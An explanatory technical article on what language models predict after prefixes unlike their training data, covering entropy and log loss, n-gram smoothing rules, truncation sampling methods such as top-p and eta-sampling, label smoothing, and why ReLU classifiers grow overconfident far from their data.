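# How language models predict the next token after prefixes far from their training data

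## What does training settle about predictions after an unusual prefix?

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which is divided into tokens. Tokens are whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, called the prefix (also the context or history), the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next. Together, these probabilities are the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. The same prefix can occur many times in a corpus with different tokens after it. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) gives the example of "The United", which can be followed by "States", "Kingdom"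 or "Nations", and a good model splits its probability among them.

It is less obvious what the distribution should look like after a prefix that resembles nothing in the training text, such as keyboard mashing or a page full of scanning errors. The model still produces one, because it computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns any set of logits into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

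Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of real text. The usual method is teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, never from its own output. A base model has had only this training, while a post-trained model has also had instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. During sampling, a lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and truncation, usually top-k or top-p, removes low-probability tokens before the draw. A finding about unusual prefixes therefore means little unless we know the kind of prefix, the stage of training and the sampling settings.

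### Entropy, log loss and calibration

The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2. It is zero when one token is certain. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) derives its maximum over *n* tokens, log *n*, which only the uniform distribution reaches. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, overall frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90 nats, while a uniform distribution has 1.10. A uniform distribution over GPT-2's whole vocabulary has 10.8 nats.

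Log loss, like entropy, is an average surprise, but it is averaged over the tokens that actually occur in reference text. If the model gave the next token in the text a probability of 0.6, the loss there is 0.51 nats; at 0.001 it is 6.9. Entropy depends only on the model's distribution. Because log loss also depends on which token comes next in the text, a model can have very low entropy and very high loss at the same prefix.

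A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for example, answers it gives 70% are right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues stress in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) that this definition depends on which set of questions is counted. A model can be calibrated on trivia and badly miscalibrated on mathematics, and calibration is not defined at a single prefix. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) applies a related notion to generated text, calling a model entropy calibrated if, on average over prompts, its entropy over its own generations equals its log loss on real text.

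### Four reference behaviours

Four simple patterns are reference points for what a model might predict far from its training data. The prediction may be nearly uniform. It may revert to the unigram distribution, which is the overall frequency of each token regardless of context. For a model choosing among fixed answers, the counterpart is the label prior, the distribution of answers it gives when the input contains no useful information. The prediction may also be overconfident, or it may stay informative, meaning that the prefix still moves it towards what actually follows.

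Suppose the true probabilities of the three toy tokens after some unusual prefix are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so the token that is rarest overall is now the most likely.

| Behaviour | Prediction | Entropy (nats) | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Unigram | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Overconfident | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 4.15 |
| Informative | 0.15, 0.25, 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

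The informative prediction has higher entropy than the unigram one and less than half its loss. A prediction can therefore be uncertain but still informative, and entropy alone is not enough to identify which predictions are informative. A low-entropy prediction is also not necessarily overconfident. For example, a probability of 0.98 on "America" after "The United States of" is confident and about right. Detecting overconfidence requires comparing the predicted probabilities with what actually follows.

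The unigram guess has a higher loss than the uniform one here because a rare token happens to be likely after this prefix. Over ordinary text, the unigram guess has the lower average loss. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) notes that the lowest loss any context-free prediction can reach is the entropy of the token frequencies. For the toy vocabulary, that entropy is 0.90, compared with a loss of 1.10 for the uniform guess.

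Real models pass through some of these states on ordinary text while they train. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token distributions of small Pythia base models (14 to 410 million parameters) on held-out text throughout training, without sampling. The distributions were close to uniform until about step 16 and moved to the unigram distribution between steps 16 and 256. The models began to use context only after that. At that point, copies that differed only in their random seed began to disagree, although the loss of each kept falling. Where the next token was rare, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. The study used ordinary prefixes, so it doesn't test unusual ones, but it shows that equally good training runs can end in different predictions where examples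 are few.

### Log loss, prefix by prefix

Write *p* for the process that produces the training text and *q* for the model. At one prefix *x*, the expected loss is −Σ *p* log *q*, summed over the possible next tokens. Adding and subtracting Σ *p* log *p* splits this into two parts. One is the entropy of the true distribution, which no model can reduce. The other is Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from truth to model, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Over a whole text, each prefix counts in proportion to π(*x*), the probability that a text begins with it:

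expected log loss = Σₓ π(*x*) · [ *H*(*p*(·|*x*)) + KL(*p*(·|*x*) ‖ *q*(·|*x*)) ]

In *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*, Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024) prove the KL part of this identity for language models in general. The entropy part does not depend on the model's parameters, so training can change only the KL part, as *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) explains.

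Training puts almost no direct pressure on what the model predicts after a very rare prefix, because the expected loss weights each prefix *x* by its probability π(*x*). If a prefix has probability 10⁻²⁰ and the prediction after it is 10 nats away from the truth, the error adds only 10⁻¹⁹ nats to the expected loss. Improving the prediction after a prefix of probability 10⁻⁶ by a thousandth of a nat reduces the expected loss by 10⁻⁹ nats, which is ten billion times as much. The rare prefix also almost certainly doesn't appear in the training data, since its expected number of occurrences in a corpus of a billion documents is 10⁻¹¹.

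If a prefix never occurred in training, the prediction after it depends on how the model stores its predictions. *LLM Biases* (2026) analyses a model with a separate row of parameters for every context, and proves that the best prediction for each context is the observed frequency of what came next, assuming each context occurred at least once. A row with no examples would get no signal from the loss. (Models built on counts have the same problem and handle it by smoothing, which gives some probability to tokens never observed after a given history.) A neural network uses the same parameters for every prediction, so each update on ordinary text also shifts the prediction after strange text, in a direction that nobody chose. The architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser all affect the final prediction.

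The same reasoning applies to calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model that is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time could lower its loss with a simple correction, and that training should already have made such an easy correction. But their argument assumes that the test questions make up a reasonably large part of the training distribution. As that share shrinks, the correction lowers the loss by less, so there is less reason to expect calibration.

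### When the prefix has probability zero

*On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines the true next-token probability as the probability of the prefix with the new token attached, divided by the probability of the prefix alone. If the prefix has probability zero, this ratio is zero over zero, which is undefined. The textbook-style *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes that conditional probabilities after such a prefix "can be arbitrarily defined", because the whole string has probability zero regardless of their values.

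Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested this by training small transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) on an artificial language whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No legal string begins "abaa", but a model can still continue it as "abaabb", which breaks the rule about order and follows the rule about equal numbers. Across 20 seeds, models trained in the ordinary way produced equal numbers of a's and b's after 43.7% of such illegal prefixes. The researchers also trained two versions with an extra loss term, one on helpful examples and one on poisoned ones. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently after illegal prefixes, which shows that test loss does not determine how a model continues them.

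Architecture also affects what a model predicts after an unusual prefix. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) reports the same test on several kinds of network trained from scratch. On the a-then-b language, the transformer kept the equal-numbers rule after 66% of illegal prefixes, an LSTM (an older recurrent design) after 38%, and Mamba, a state-space model, after 30%. Chance was 15%, and the networks' test losses were nearly identical. Part of the reason the 66% is higher than the earlier 43.7% may be that these figures are the best values reached during training. On another language, b's followed by an even number of a's, the LSTM kept the count even after every illegal prefix and the transformer after only 7%. The transformer also did badly on legal prefixes there (16%), so it mostly failed to learn the language, and only secondarily failed to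 extrapolate.

In natural language, nobody can show that a given string has probability exactly zero, since even keyboard mashing appears on the web. Reizinger and colleagues therefore prove a version for very small probabilities. They start from an idealised distribution that can do in-context learning, meaning it can pick up a task from examples in the prefix. For any KL distance, however small, they construct a second distribution within that distance of the first that gets the task wrong on sufficiently long prompts. So if every possible string has some probability, there is a defined right answer after any prefix, but training does little to determine whether the model gives it.

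When the true conditional is undefined or unknowable, a prediction must be judged by some other standard. In the artificial languages, that standard is the rule the prefix has not yet broken. Mészáros and colleagues also propose a more general ideal, which weights every computable explanation of the training data by its simplicity, so that the simplest dominates the prediction. This ideal is uncomputable, so it can guide thinking but cannot be used to score a real model. A practical task can supply its own standard. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) defines the shift relative to the task because the training distribution is often inaccessible. For example, adding deliberate typos to a question does not change its answer. In other cases, the prediction can be compared with a real source, such as what the people who wrote the garbled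 text wrote next. For a string of random tokens, there may be no standard, and one can then only describe which of the four reference behaviours the model shows.

### Choosing the prediction on purpose

If training does not determine the prediction after an unlikely prefix, a designer can choose it, as Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) do in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*. Their tokens are an opponent's moves in a repeated game, and a player responds to the model's forecast of the next move. They measure failure by regret, which is how much worse the player does on average than the best single action in hindsight. A player who relies on a model that forecasts typical opponents perfectly can still have large regret against an opponent who plays to defeat the model.

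Their algorithm uses the original model until that model's regret exceeds that of a simple fallback by a set margin, then switches to the fallback for good. The fallback is a Polya urn, which predicts each move in proportion to one plus the number of times it has occurred so far. After seven 1s and one 0, for example, the next move is 1 with probability 8/10. This is effectively a unigram distribution computed from the prefix. Sequences from the original distribution seldom trigger the switch, so the new model is very close to the original in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities the two models give to any event. That distance is at most |*A*|·*T*^(−α), for |*A*| actions, *T* rounds and an adjustable α. With two actions, 1,024 rounds and α = 2, the bound is about two in a million. The new model also has low regret against every opponent.

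Mohri and colleagues point out that a gap that small also means no training procedure could efficiently learn the new behaviour from ordinary samples, so they had to supply it in their experiment. They trained a three-layer transformer on random bits and added urn sequences on which the original model had reached high regret, leaving the part of each urn sequence before that happened out of the loss. The network thus learned what to predict after an odd prefix without learning that odd prefixes are common. With the player responding at a low softmax temperature, the network's regret vanished on all eight test processes, and its performance on the original process did not get worse. Its next-token predictions differed from the original model's by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.016 between two copies of the original with different seeds. Over whole sequences the distance was 0.76, compared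 with 0.42 for the two copies, so the trained network is far from the theoretical bound.

This repair is not always possible if the model's prediction can depend only on a window of recent tokens, which in the paper's proof is half the length of the game. For some models, every alternative with the same window either differs noticeably from the original or has high regret against some opponent. Typical and hostile sequences can look alike within the window, but a longer window removes this obstacle.

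### New is not the same as far

Nearly every long prefix is new, so a prefix's novelty alone doesn't mean that training gives the model no guidance. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for sequences from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the corpus was collected. The Pile lacked 5% of the two-token sequences, 98% of the ten-token sequences and all of the hundred-token sequences. Averaged over positions in the text, the longest run of preceding tokens that also appeared in the Pile was 4.74 tokens. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) report somewhat longer matches, with a median of six tokens, for held-out documents from the Pile itself, after filtering out training documents that overlapped with the held-out ones.

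Ordinary prefixes can also have very low probability. At two nats per token, an ordinary passage of 100 tokens has a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the 10⁻²⁰ of the earlier example. But countless similar passages share its grammar, topic or line of argument. Together they carry most of the weight in the loss, and because the model's parameters are shared, what it learns from them also shapes its predictions for the new passage. An out-of-distribution prefix lacks similar passages of this kind. It would be very unlikely under the process that produced the training text, even for its length, and it differs from that text in ways that matter for prediction.

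A prefix can be far from the training data in several ways:

- Unfamiliar content is fluent text about something the training data barely covers, such as a question about an invented person. The form of the answer is predictable even when the fact is not.
- Corrupted text has typos, scrambled words or scanning errors, and part of the original meaning survives.
- A model's own output becomes its prefix during generation. Teacher forcing never includes this case, and the resulting mismatch has the name exposure bias.
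- Wrong answers can sit in an otherwise normal context, for instance worked examples with false labels. Every sentence may be fluent, and the right continuation is then ambiguous between the truth and the pattern.
- Non-text data includes random tokens, raw bytes and columns of measurements. Some of it has a structure of its own that a model could pick up.
- Excessive length means a prefix longer than any in training, even if each stretch of it is ordinary.

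These can overlap. A model that continues its own text for long enough may produce a prefix that is self-generated, full of errors and too long.

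## How does smoothing shape the prediction after an unseen history?

An n-gram model predicts the next word from the last *n* − 1 words, using counts of which words followed them in the training text. N-gram models were the standard way to model language before neural networks replaced them. Their predictions after an unseen history follow an explicit rule, so we can calculate them exactly.

In *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, Chen and Goodman (1998) introduce n-gram counts with a corpus of three sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". The corpus contains 15 words, 11 of them different. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two. The pair "Cher read" never occurs in this corpus, so the relative frequency of every word after it is zero divided by zero.

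Add-one smoothing adds one to every count before dividing. With a vocabulary of 11 words, a word that followed the history *r* times out of *c* gets a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*c* + 11). After an unseen history, *r* and *c* are both zero, so the prediction is uniform, with a probability of 1/11 for each word.

Backoff drops the oldest word of the unseen history and uses the shorter history instead. Here that leaves "read", which occurs three times in the corpus, twice before "a" and once before "Moby", so the prediction is 2/3 for "a" and 1/3 for "Moby". A complete backoff model lowers both a little to leave some probability for words that never followed "read". Interpolation mixes the predictions from histories of different lengths. With half the weight on what follows "read" and half on overall word frequencies, "a" gets 0.40, "Moby" 0.20 and "read" 0.10, and the other eight words share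 0.30.

After "read Cher", a shorter history doesn't help, because no word follows "Cher" anywhere in the corpus. Backoff and interpolation then give the unigram distribution. Kneser–Ney smoothing uses a different count at this last stage, namely how many different words each word follows. "A" and "book" both occur twice, but "a" only ever follows "read", while "book" follows both "a" and "different". If the start of a sentence also counts as a preceding word, the predictions after "read Cher" are:

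| Rule | "read" | "a" | "book" | Each of the other eight words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Backoff or interpolation, ending in the unigram distribution | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Kneser–Ney | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

All three rows come from the same corpus, so they differ only because of the rule the designer chose. Chen and Goodman give a reason for each step away from the uniform distribution. If neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs in a corpus, add-one smoothing makes them equally likely, although "the" is far more common than "thou". The unigram distribution fixes this, but it can overestimate a word like "Francisco", which may be frequent but almost always follows "San". Its overall frequency is a poor guide to how likely it is after a new history, and Kneser–Ney gives it a low probability there.

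"An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling" reports that a modified version of Kneser–Ney consistently had the lowest loss on ordinary test text. This result covers new word combinations in normal prose, but it doesn't show which fallback is best after gibberish.

The fallback also affects predictions after familiar histories. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives counts from a small corpus of restaurant queries, where "to" follows "want" 608 times out of 927. Add-one smoothing lowers its probability from 0.66 to 0.26, because it adds one to the count of each of the 1,446 words in the vocabulary. Better methods give the fallback less weight when there is more evidence. In Witten–Bell smoothing, if a history occurred *c* times with *u* different next words, the fallback's weight is *u*/(*u* + *c*). The weight is one half for a history that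 occurred once, and about 5% for one that occurred 1,000 times with 50 different next words. Such an n-gram model therefore shifts gradually towards its fallback as histories become rarer.

### One stray token

A poor fallback can do much more damage when a model generates text than when it scores text. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) demonstrated this in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* with a 5-gram model trained on 10,000 documents from the Pile. Without smoothing, the model produced locally coherent text, such as a passage about a quadcopter's flight controller. They then smoothed it with the uniform distribution and sampled again, without truncation. The new sample started like a medical article but soon turned into strings such as "ruled restrainedcombeblow uncle cowork".

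The uniform part of the mixture occasionally supplies a token that never followed the current four-token history in the training data. The next history contains this token, so it is new, and the prediction after it is entirely uniform, which makes the next token random too. Four random tokens almost never form a history that the model has counts for, so the text practically never becomes coherent again.

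The model stays on unfamiliar histories permanently because it falls back to a uniform distribution. A model that instead backs off to shorter histories would continue with words that usually follow the stray token, and could return to familiar histories within a few words.

Even a small chance of producing a stray token adds up over many steps. If the chance is 1% at each step, the chance of at least one stray token in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 0.1% per step, it takes 1,000 steps to reach 63%.

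### A neural model as a mixture

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that we think of a neural language model in the same way, as a true distribution plus some smoothing:

model(*x*) = λ · true(*x*) + (1 − λ) · *Q*(*x*)

*Q* is close to uniform, with every token's probability within a fixed percentage of 1/|*V*|, where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The weight λ depends on the prefix but stays above a constant such as 0.8. With GPT-2's vocabulary and λ = 0.99, a token that can't come next gets a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, but there are so many of these tokens that together they get close to 1%.

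Although nobody adds *Q* on purpose, the researchers argue that log loss leads a model to smooth its predictions this way, because the loss on a token goes to infinity as its predicted probability goes to zero. Unless a model can identify exactly which tokens are impossible, it has to give every token some probability. They suggest that training for a single epoch adds to the effect, since every update then uses new text that could contain something unexpected.

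Suppose a model has a list of plausible next tokens, and the next token in real text is off the list a fraction *s* of the time. If the model gives off-list tokens a total probability of ε, the part of its expected loss that depends on ε is −*s* log ε − (1 − *s*) log(1 − ε). This is lowest at ε = *s*, so if the next token is off the list 1% of the time, the model should give off-list tokens a total probability of 1%.

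The total reserved probability is then right, but most of the tokens that receive it are wrong. When a human writer uses a word that the model didn't expect, the word still makes sense in the text. A near-uniform reserve covers some 50,000 tokens, nearly all of which make no sense there. This does little harm in scoring, where giving every token some probability protects against very large losses. In sampling, the same reserve produces a nonsensical token about once every hundred steps.

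### Truncation as desmoothing

Practitioners were removing low-probability tokens before this explanation existed. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. It described the rest of the distribution as an "unreliable tail". In the mixture account, truncation is desmoothing, an attempt to recover the set of tokens that have nonzero probability under the true distribution.

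Under this account, smoothing alone can never give a token more than a small probability, so a token above that level must belong to the true support and truncation should keep it. Hewitt and colleagues point out that top-p sampling breaks this rule. GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation. A fixed probability threshold, which they call epsilon-sampling, removes too many tokens after "The", where thousands of words are reasonable and each has a low probability.

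Their eta-sampling keeps a token if its probability is above

η = min(ε, √ε · exp(−*H*)),

where *H* is the entropy of the model's prediction in nats. The term exp(−*H*) is the probability each token would have in a uniform distribution with that entropy. With ε = 0.0009, the threshold stays at 0.0009 up to an entropy of 3.5 nats. At 6 nats it is about 0.00007, so many more tokens survive.

The researchers tested eta-sampling on GPT-2 base models with ordinary web text as prefixes. They used MAUVE, an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of generated texts resembles human text. With GPT-2 large, the two truncation methods scored almost the same, 0.935 for eta-sampling and 0.932 for top-p, while sampling without truncation scored clearly lower, at 0.845. When people judged whether the end of a long document fitted its beginning, they preferred eta-sampling 53% of the time and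 top-p 40%.

"Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing" also tests GPT-2 large on the opening words of Wikipedia biographies, with the last three tokens repeated five more times. The model kept repeating in 47% of continuations with top-p and 26% with eta-sampling. Top-p often left the repeating token as the only option, so the model's small probability of breaking the loop had no effect. This stricter cutoff helped on a prompt listing countries and their capitals, where top-p allowed only the correct capital but eta-sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern.

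About a dozen truncation rules are now in use. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, compared eight pairs of settings on grade-school maths problems, using the open model Qwen3-1.7B at temperature 1, and found that accuracy within a pair never differed by more than about 2.4 percentage points. But even with shared random draws, two common settings produced different text in 93.5% of runs of 1,024 tokens. Short maths answers are an easy case for truncation, because the methods were designed for open-ended writing.

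### Does the account fit real models?

The mixture is an idealisation, and nobody can measure λ and *Q* directly because nobody can identify true zeros in natural language. Eta-sampling also assumes that the model's high-entropy predictions contain less smoothing than its low-entropy ones, which Hewitt and colleagues call "probably the most tenuous assumption". They justify it by arguing that a model usually makes a high-entropy prediction because it has seen many different continuations, as it has after "The".

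Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the predictions of Pythia base models with next-token counts from their training corpus, without sampling any text. The comparison used total variation distance (0 for identical distributions, 1 for no overlap). Contrary to the earlier evidence, the distance tended to be larger for prefixes whose counts had higher entropy, among those that occurred at least 10,000 times (a rank correlation of +0.81 for the 12-billion-parameter model).

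A model's prediction can be too flat even when the model has had plenty of examples. One fragment of Java code ending in "private String" occurred 14,151 times. The counts of the tokens that followed it had an entropy of 5.7 nats, while the model's prediction had an entropy of 6.9 nats. The distance between the two distributions was 0.79.

This mismatch may also arise because the model nearly always saw that fragment with other code in front of it. Pythia trains on windows of 2,048 tokens, and only about seven of the 14,151 occurrences would have been at the start of a window. The count therefore overstates how familiar the bare fragment is as a prefix. This would fit Izzo's finding that the match was better for longer prefixes, although the paper attributes that to the transformer architecture.

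At the other extreme, models smooth very little on some prefixes. Spreading 1% of the probability uniformly over the vocabulary would by itself produce an entropy of about 0.16 nats. In the tenth of prefixes that the largest Pythia model matched best, mostly templates and repetitive code, its median entropy was 0.0007 nats. So the amount of smoothing varies widely, and it can be close to zero where the assumption behind eta-sampling allows the most smoothing.

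Izzo does support the more general idea that models spread probability over more tokens when they have little evidence. In the tenth of prefixes where the 12-billion-parameter model's predictions matched the counts worst, its mean entropy was 4.5 nats, compared with 2.9 over all prefixes. Many of these prefixes occurred only once or twice, such as "there are some pretty serious challenges, like". The model didn't memorise the one continuation of that prefix in the corpus. Its entropy there was 6.2 nats, equivalent to an even choice among roughly 500 tokens, which is still far from uniform over the whole vocabulary.

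Every prefix in the study came from the training corpus, so it doesn't tell us what happens after a truly unseen one.

### Another reason why truncation works

Truncation could also work for a reason unrelated to hedging. Before the softmax, a language model summarises the prefix in a hidden state, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get some 50,000 logits. The logits can't all vary independently, so there are many distributions the model can't produce, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. When the model raises the probability of one token, it may also have to raise that of an unsuitable one.

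Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, start from the errors that such a limit produces. Suppose the model never underestimates the log-probability of any token by more than δ. The model then gives every token at least exp(−δ) times its true probability. Since the probabilities must add up to one, it can't overestimate any token's probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ). A threshold at that level therefore removes every token whose true probability is zero.

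This explains why using a threshold is sensible, but not why people choose the values they do. The guarantee holds at a threshold of 0.0009 only if the model underestimates no token's probability by more than about 0.09%, and real models make far larger errors. If a model gives even one token half its true probability, the threshold needed for the guarantee rises to 0.5.

Knowing the matrix allows a better method than a threshold. In an example with three tokens and a hidden state of one number, the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Given the matrix and a limit on the size of the errors, Finlayson and colleagues show that the second and third tokens must have non-zero true probabilities, while the first token's might be zero. Their method therefore rejects the token at 0.33 and keeps the one at 0.17, which no threshold could do.

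With GPT-2 on open-ended web text, no method scored best on MAUVE at every model size. With stricter truncation, however, the new method beat eta-sampling at all four sizes, scoring 89.6 out of 100 against 87.1 with GPT-2 XL. Scores also rose as the method used more information from the matrix, which is fairly direct evidence that the bottleneck causes some of the errors.

The bottleneck, the limit that a model's number of dimensions puts on its logits, probably doesn't cause most of the smoothing. Izzo fitted the next-token counts of about 84,000 prefixes with a table of logits under the same kind of limit, using the 2,560 dimensions of a mid-sized Pythia model but no transformer. The table fit the counts much more closely than any trained model did, including the largest, so the trained models smooth more than the bottleneck requires. However, they had to make around 300 billion predictions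 in training, and it isn't known whether such a close fit is possible at that scale.

Hedging and the bottleneck can both affect the same model. Under either explanation, the unwanted probability can be spread unevenly, and the Pythia results suggest that it often is.

### Training towards uniform on purpose

Label smoothing mixes a uniform distribution into the training target. Normally the target gives the observed next token a probability of 1 and all others 0. With a smoothing rate β and *K* possible tokens, the observed token's target becomes 1 − β + β/*K*, and every other token gets β/*K*. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) show in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that this is equivalent to adding a penalty for predictions far from uniform.

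If *p* is the true distribution after some prefix, the best prediction under the new loss is (1 − β)*p* + β/*K*. This is the mixture from earlier, with λ = 1 − β and *Q* exactly uniform. At β = 0.1, the model should never be more than about 90% confident, even when the next token is certain. Without truncation, a model that matched this target perfectly would draw a token outside the support of *p* almost one time in ten, and almost certainly at least once within 100 tokens.

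The penalty applies only to prefixes in the training data. It may also affect predictions after less familiar prefixes through the shared parameters, but the loss doesn't guarantee a uniform prediction there, whereas add-one smoothing does.

Most of the recent interest in smoothing is in fine-tuning, because instruction tuning tends to make models overconfident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found worse calibration after tuning in every language tested, and suggests label smoothing as a remedy. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on instructions, with and without label smoothing, and tested them on multiple-choice exam questions. Label smoothing reduced calibration error and hardly changed accuracy. It clearly helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but helped the 3-billion and 1-billion models much less.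 They argue that a small hidden state combined with a large vocabulary already limits how confident a model can become, which leaves less overconfidence to correct.

Smoothing doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on four sets of maths problems. Accuracy rose by less than one point on two of them, was almost unchanged on the third and fell from 44.7% to 41.5% on the fourth. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried five smoothing rates on a tool-use task with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best rate gained about three points, and some rates did worse than no smoothing. Softening the target based on the context did better than all five, so the gain depends on which tokens receive the extra probability.

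Label smoothing doesn't appear to be standard in training current language models. The usual pretraining loss doesn't include it, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows from the code of nanoGPT, a small open implementation of GPT. For instruction tuning, Huang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that label smoothing had yet to be widely adopted, and the two accuracy studies from 2026 include it only as a baseline. Leading labs rarely publish their exact training losses, so its use in the largest models is harder to rule out. Translation models have used it more often, including some in the experiments on error recovery discussed later.

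## Do neural networks become cautious or overconfident far from their data?

Unlike an n-gram model, a neural network has no fallback rule written by its designer, so researchers have to derive or measure what it does with unfamiliar inputs. Most of this research is on classifiers, usually of images, which assign a probability to each label in a fixed set. A classifier's confidence is the highest of these probabilities.

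Two well-known results seem to contradict each other. One is a proof that a common kind of network becomes certain about almost any input if we scale the input up far enough. The other comes from experiments where predictions on unfamiliar inputs drifted towards the best guess one could make without seeing the input.

### Certainty along a ray

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the first result for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

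Multiplying an input *x* by a growing factor α moves it along a straight ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so the ray can't return to one it has left, and since there are finitely many, it eventually stays in one. In that region, the logit of each class is a slope times α, plus a constant. Unless the two highest slopes are equal, the gap between the top logit and every other grows without limit, so the softmax probability of the top class approaches 1.

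For example, suppose that in the last region the logit for "cat" is 0.3α + 1 and the logit for "dog" is 0.1α + 2. The gap is 0.2α − 1, so the probability of "cat" rises with α whether or not the input resembles a cat. It is 0.50 at α = 5, 0.73 at α = 10, 0.95 at α = 20 and 0.9999 at α = 50. A higher softmax temperature only delays the rise. At a temperature of 10, the probability is 0.71 at α = 50 but above 0.9999 again by α = 500.

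The scaling factor can be small. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers).

Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the prediction is nearly uniform.

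GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many transformers, doesn't prevent the growth. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small GELU networks to output *x*² for inputs between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the outputs of 14 networks grew without limit in both directions. At *x* = 200, where the right answer is 40,000, a network with 64 hidden units gave about 1,100 because it continued roughly in a straight line.

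### Drift towards a constant

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 72% confidence on photographs of scenes from another dataset. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, it was more confident on the familiar one about 95% of the time.

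The confidence could still be far too high in absolute terms. A digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on random Gaussian noise. Among text models, a simple sentiment classifier trained on film reviews averaged 62% on product reviews, where the minimum with two labels is 50%. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire averaged 93% on weblogs, which are closer to its training text.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed a more general pattern. They define the optimal constant solution as the single output *f* that minimises the average training loss when the model can't see the input:

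*f*\* = argmin over *f* of (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*, *yᵢ*)

Here *yᵢ* are the training labels and *L* is the loss. With log loss, the solution is the frequency of each label in the training data. With squared error, it is the average label. They hypothesize that predictions move towards this constant as inputs become less familiar.

To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a second, simple model, a discriminator, to tell the training examples from those in a new dataset. The score is the average probability the discriminator assigns to the new examples being new. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the discriminator separates them perfectly. The researchers point out that a dataset with a high score isn't always hard for the original model. If a test set contained only the red cars from the training distribution, the discriminator could easily recognise it as different,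 but the original model might still classify every car correctly.

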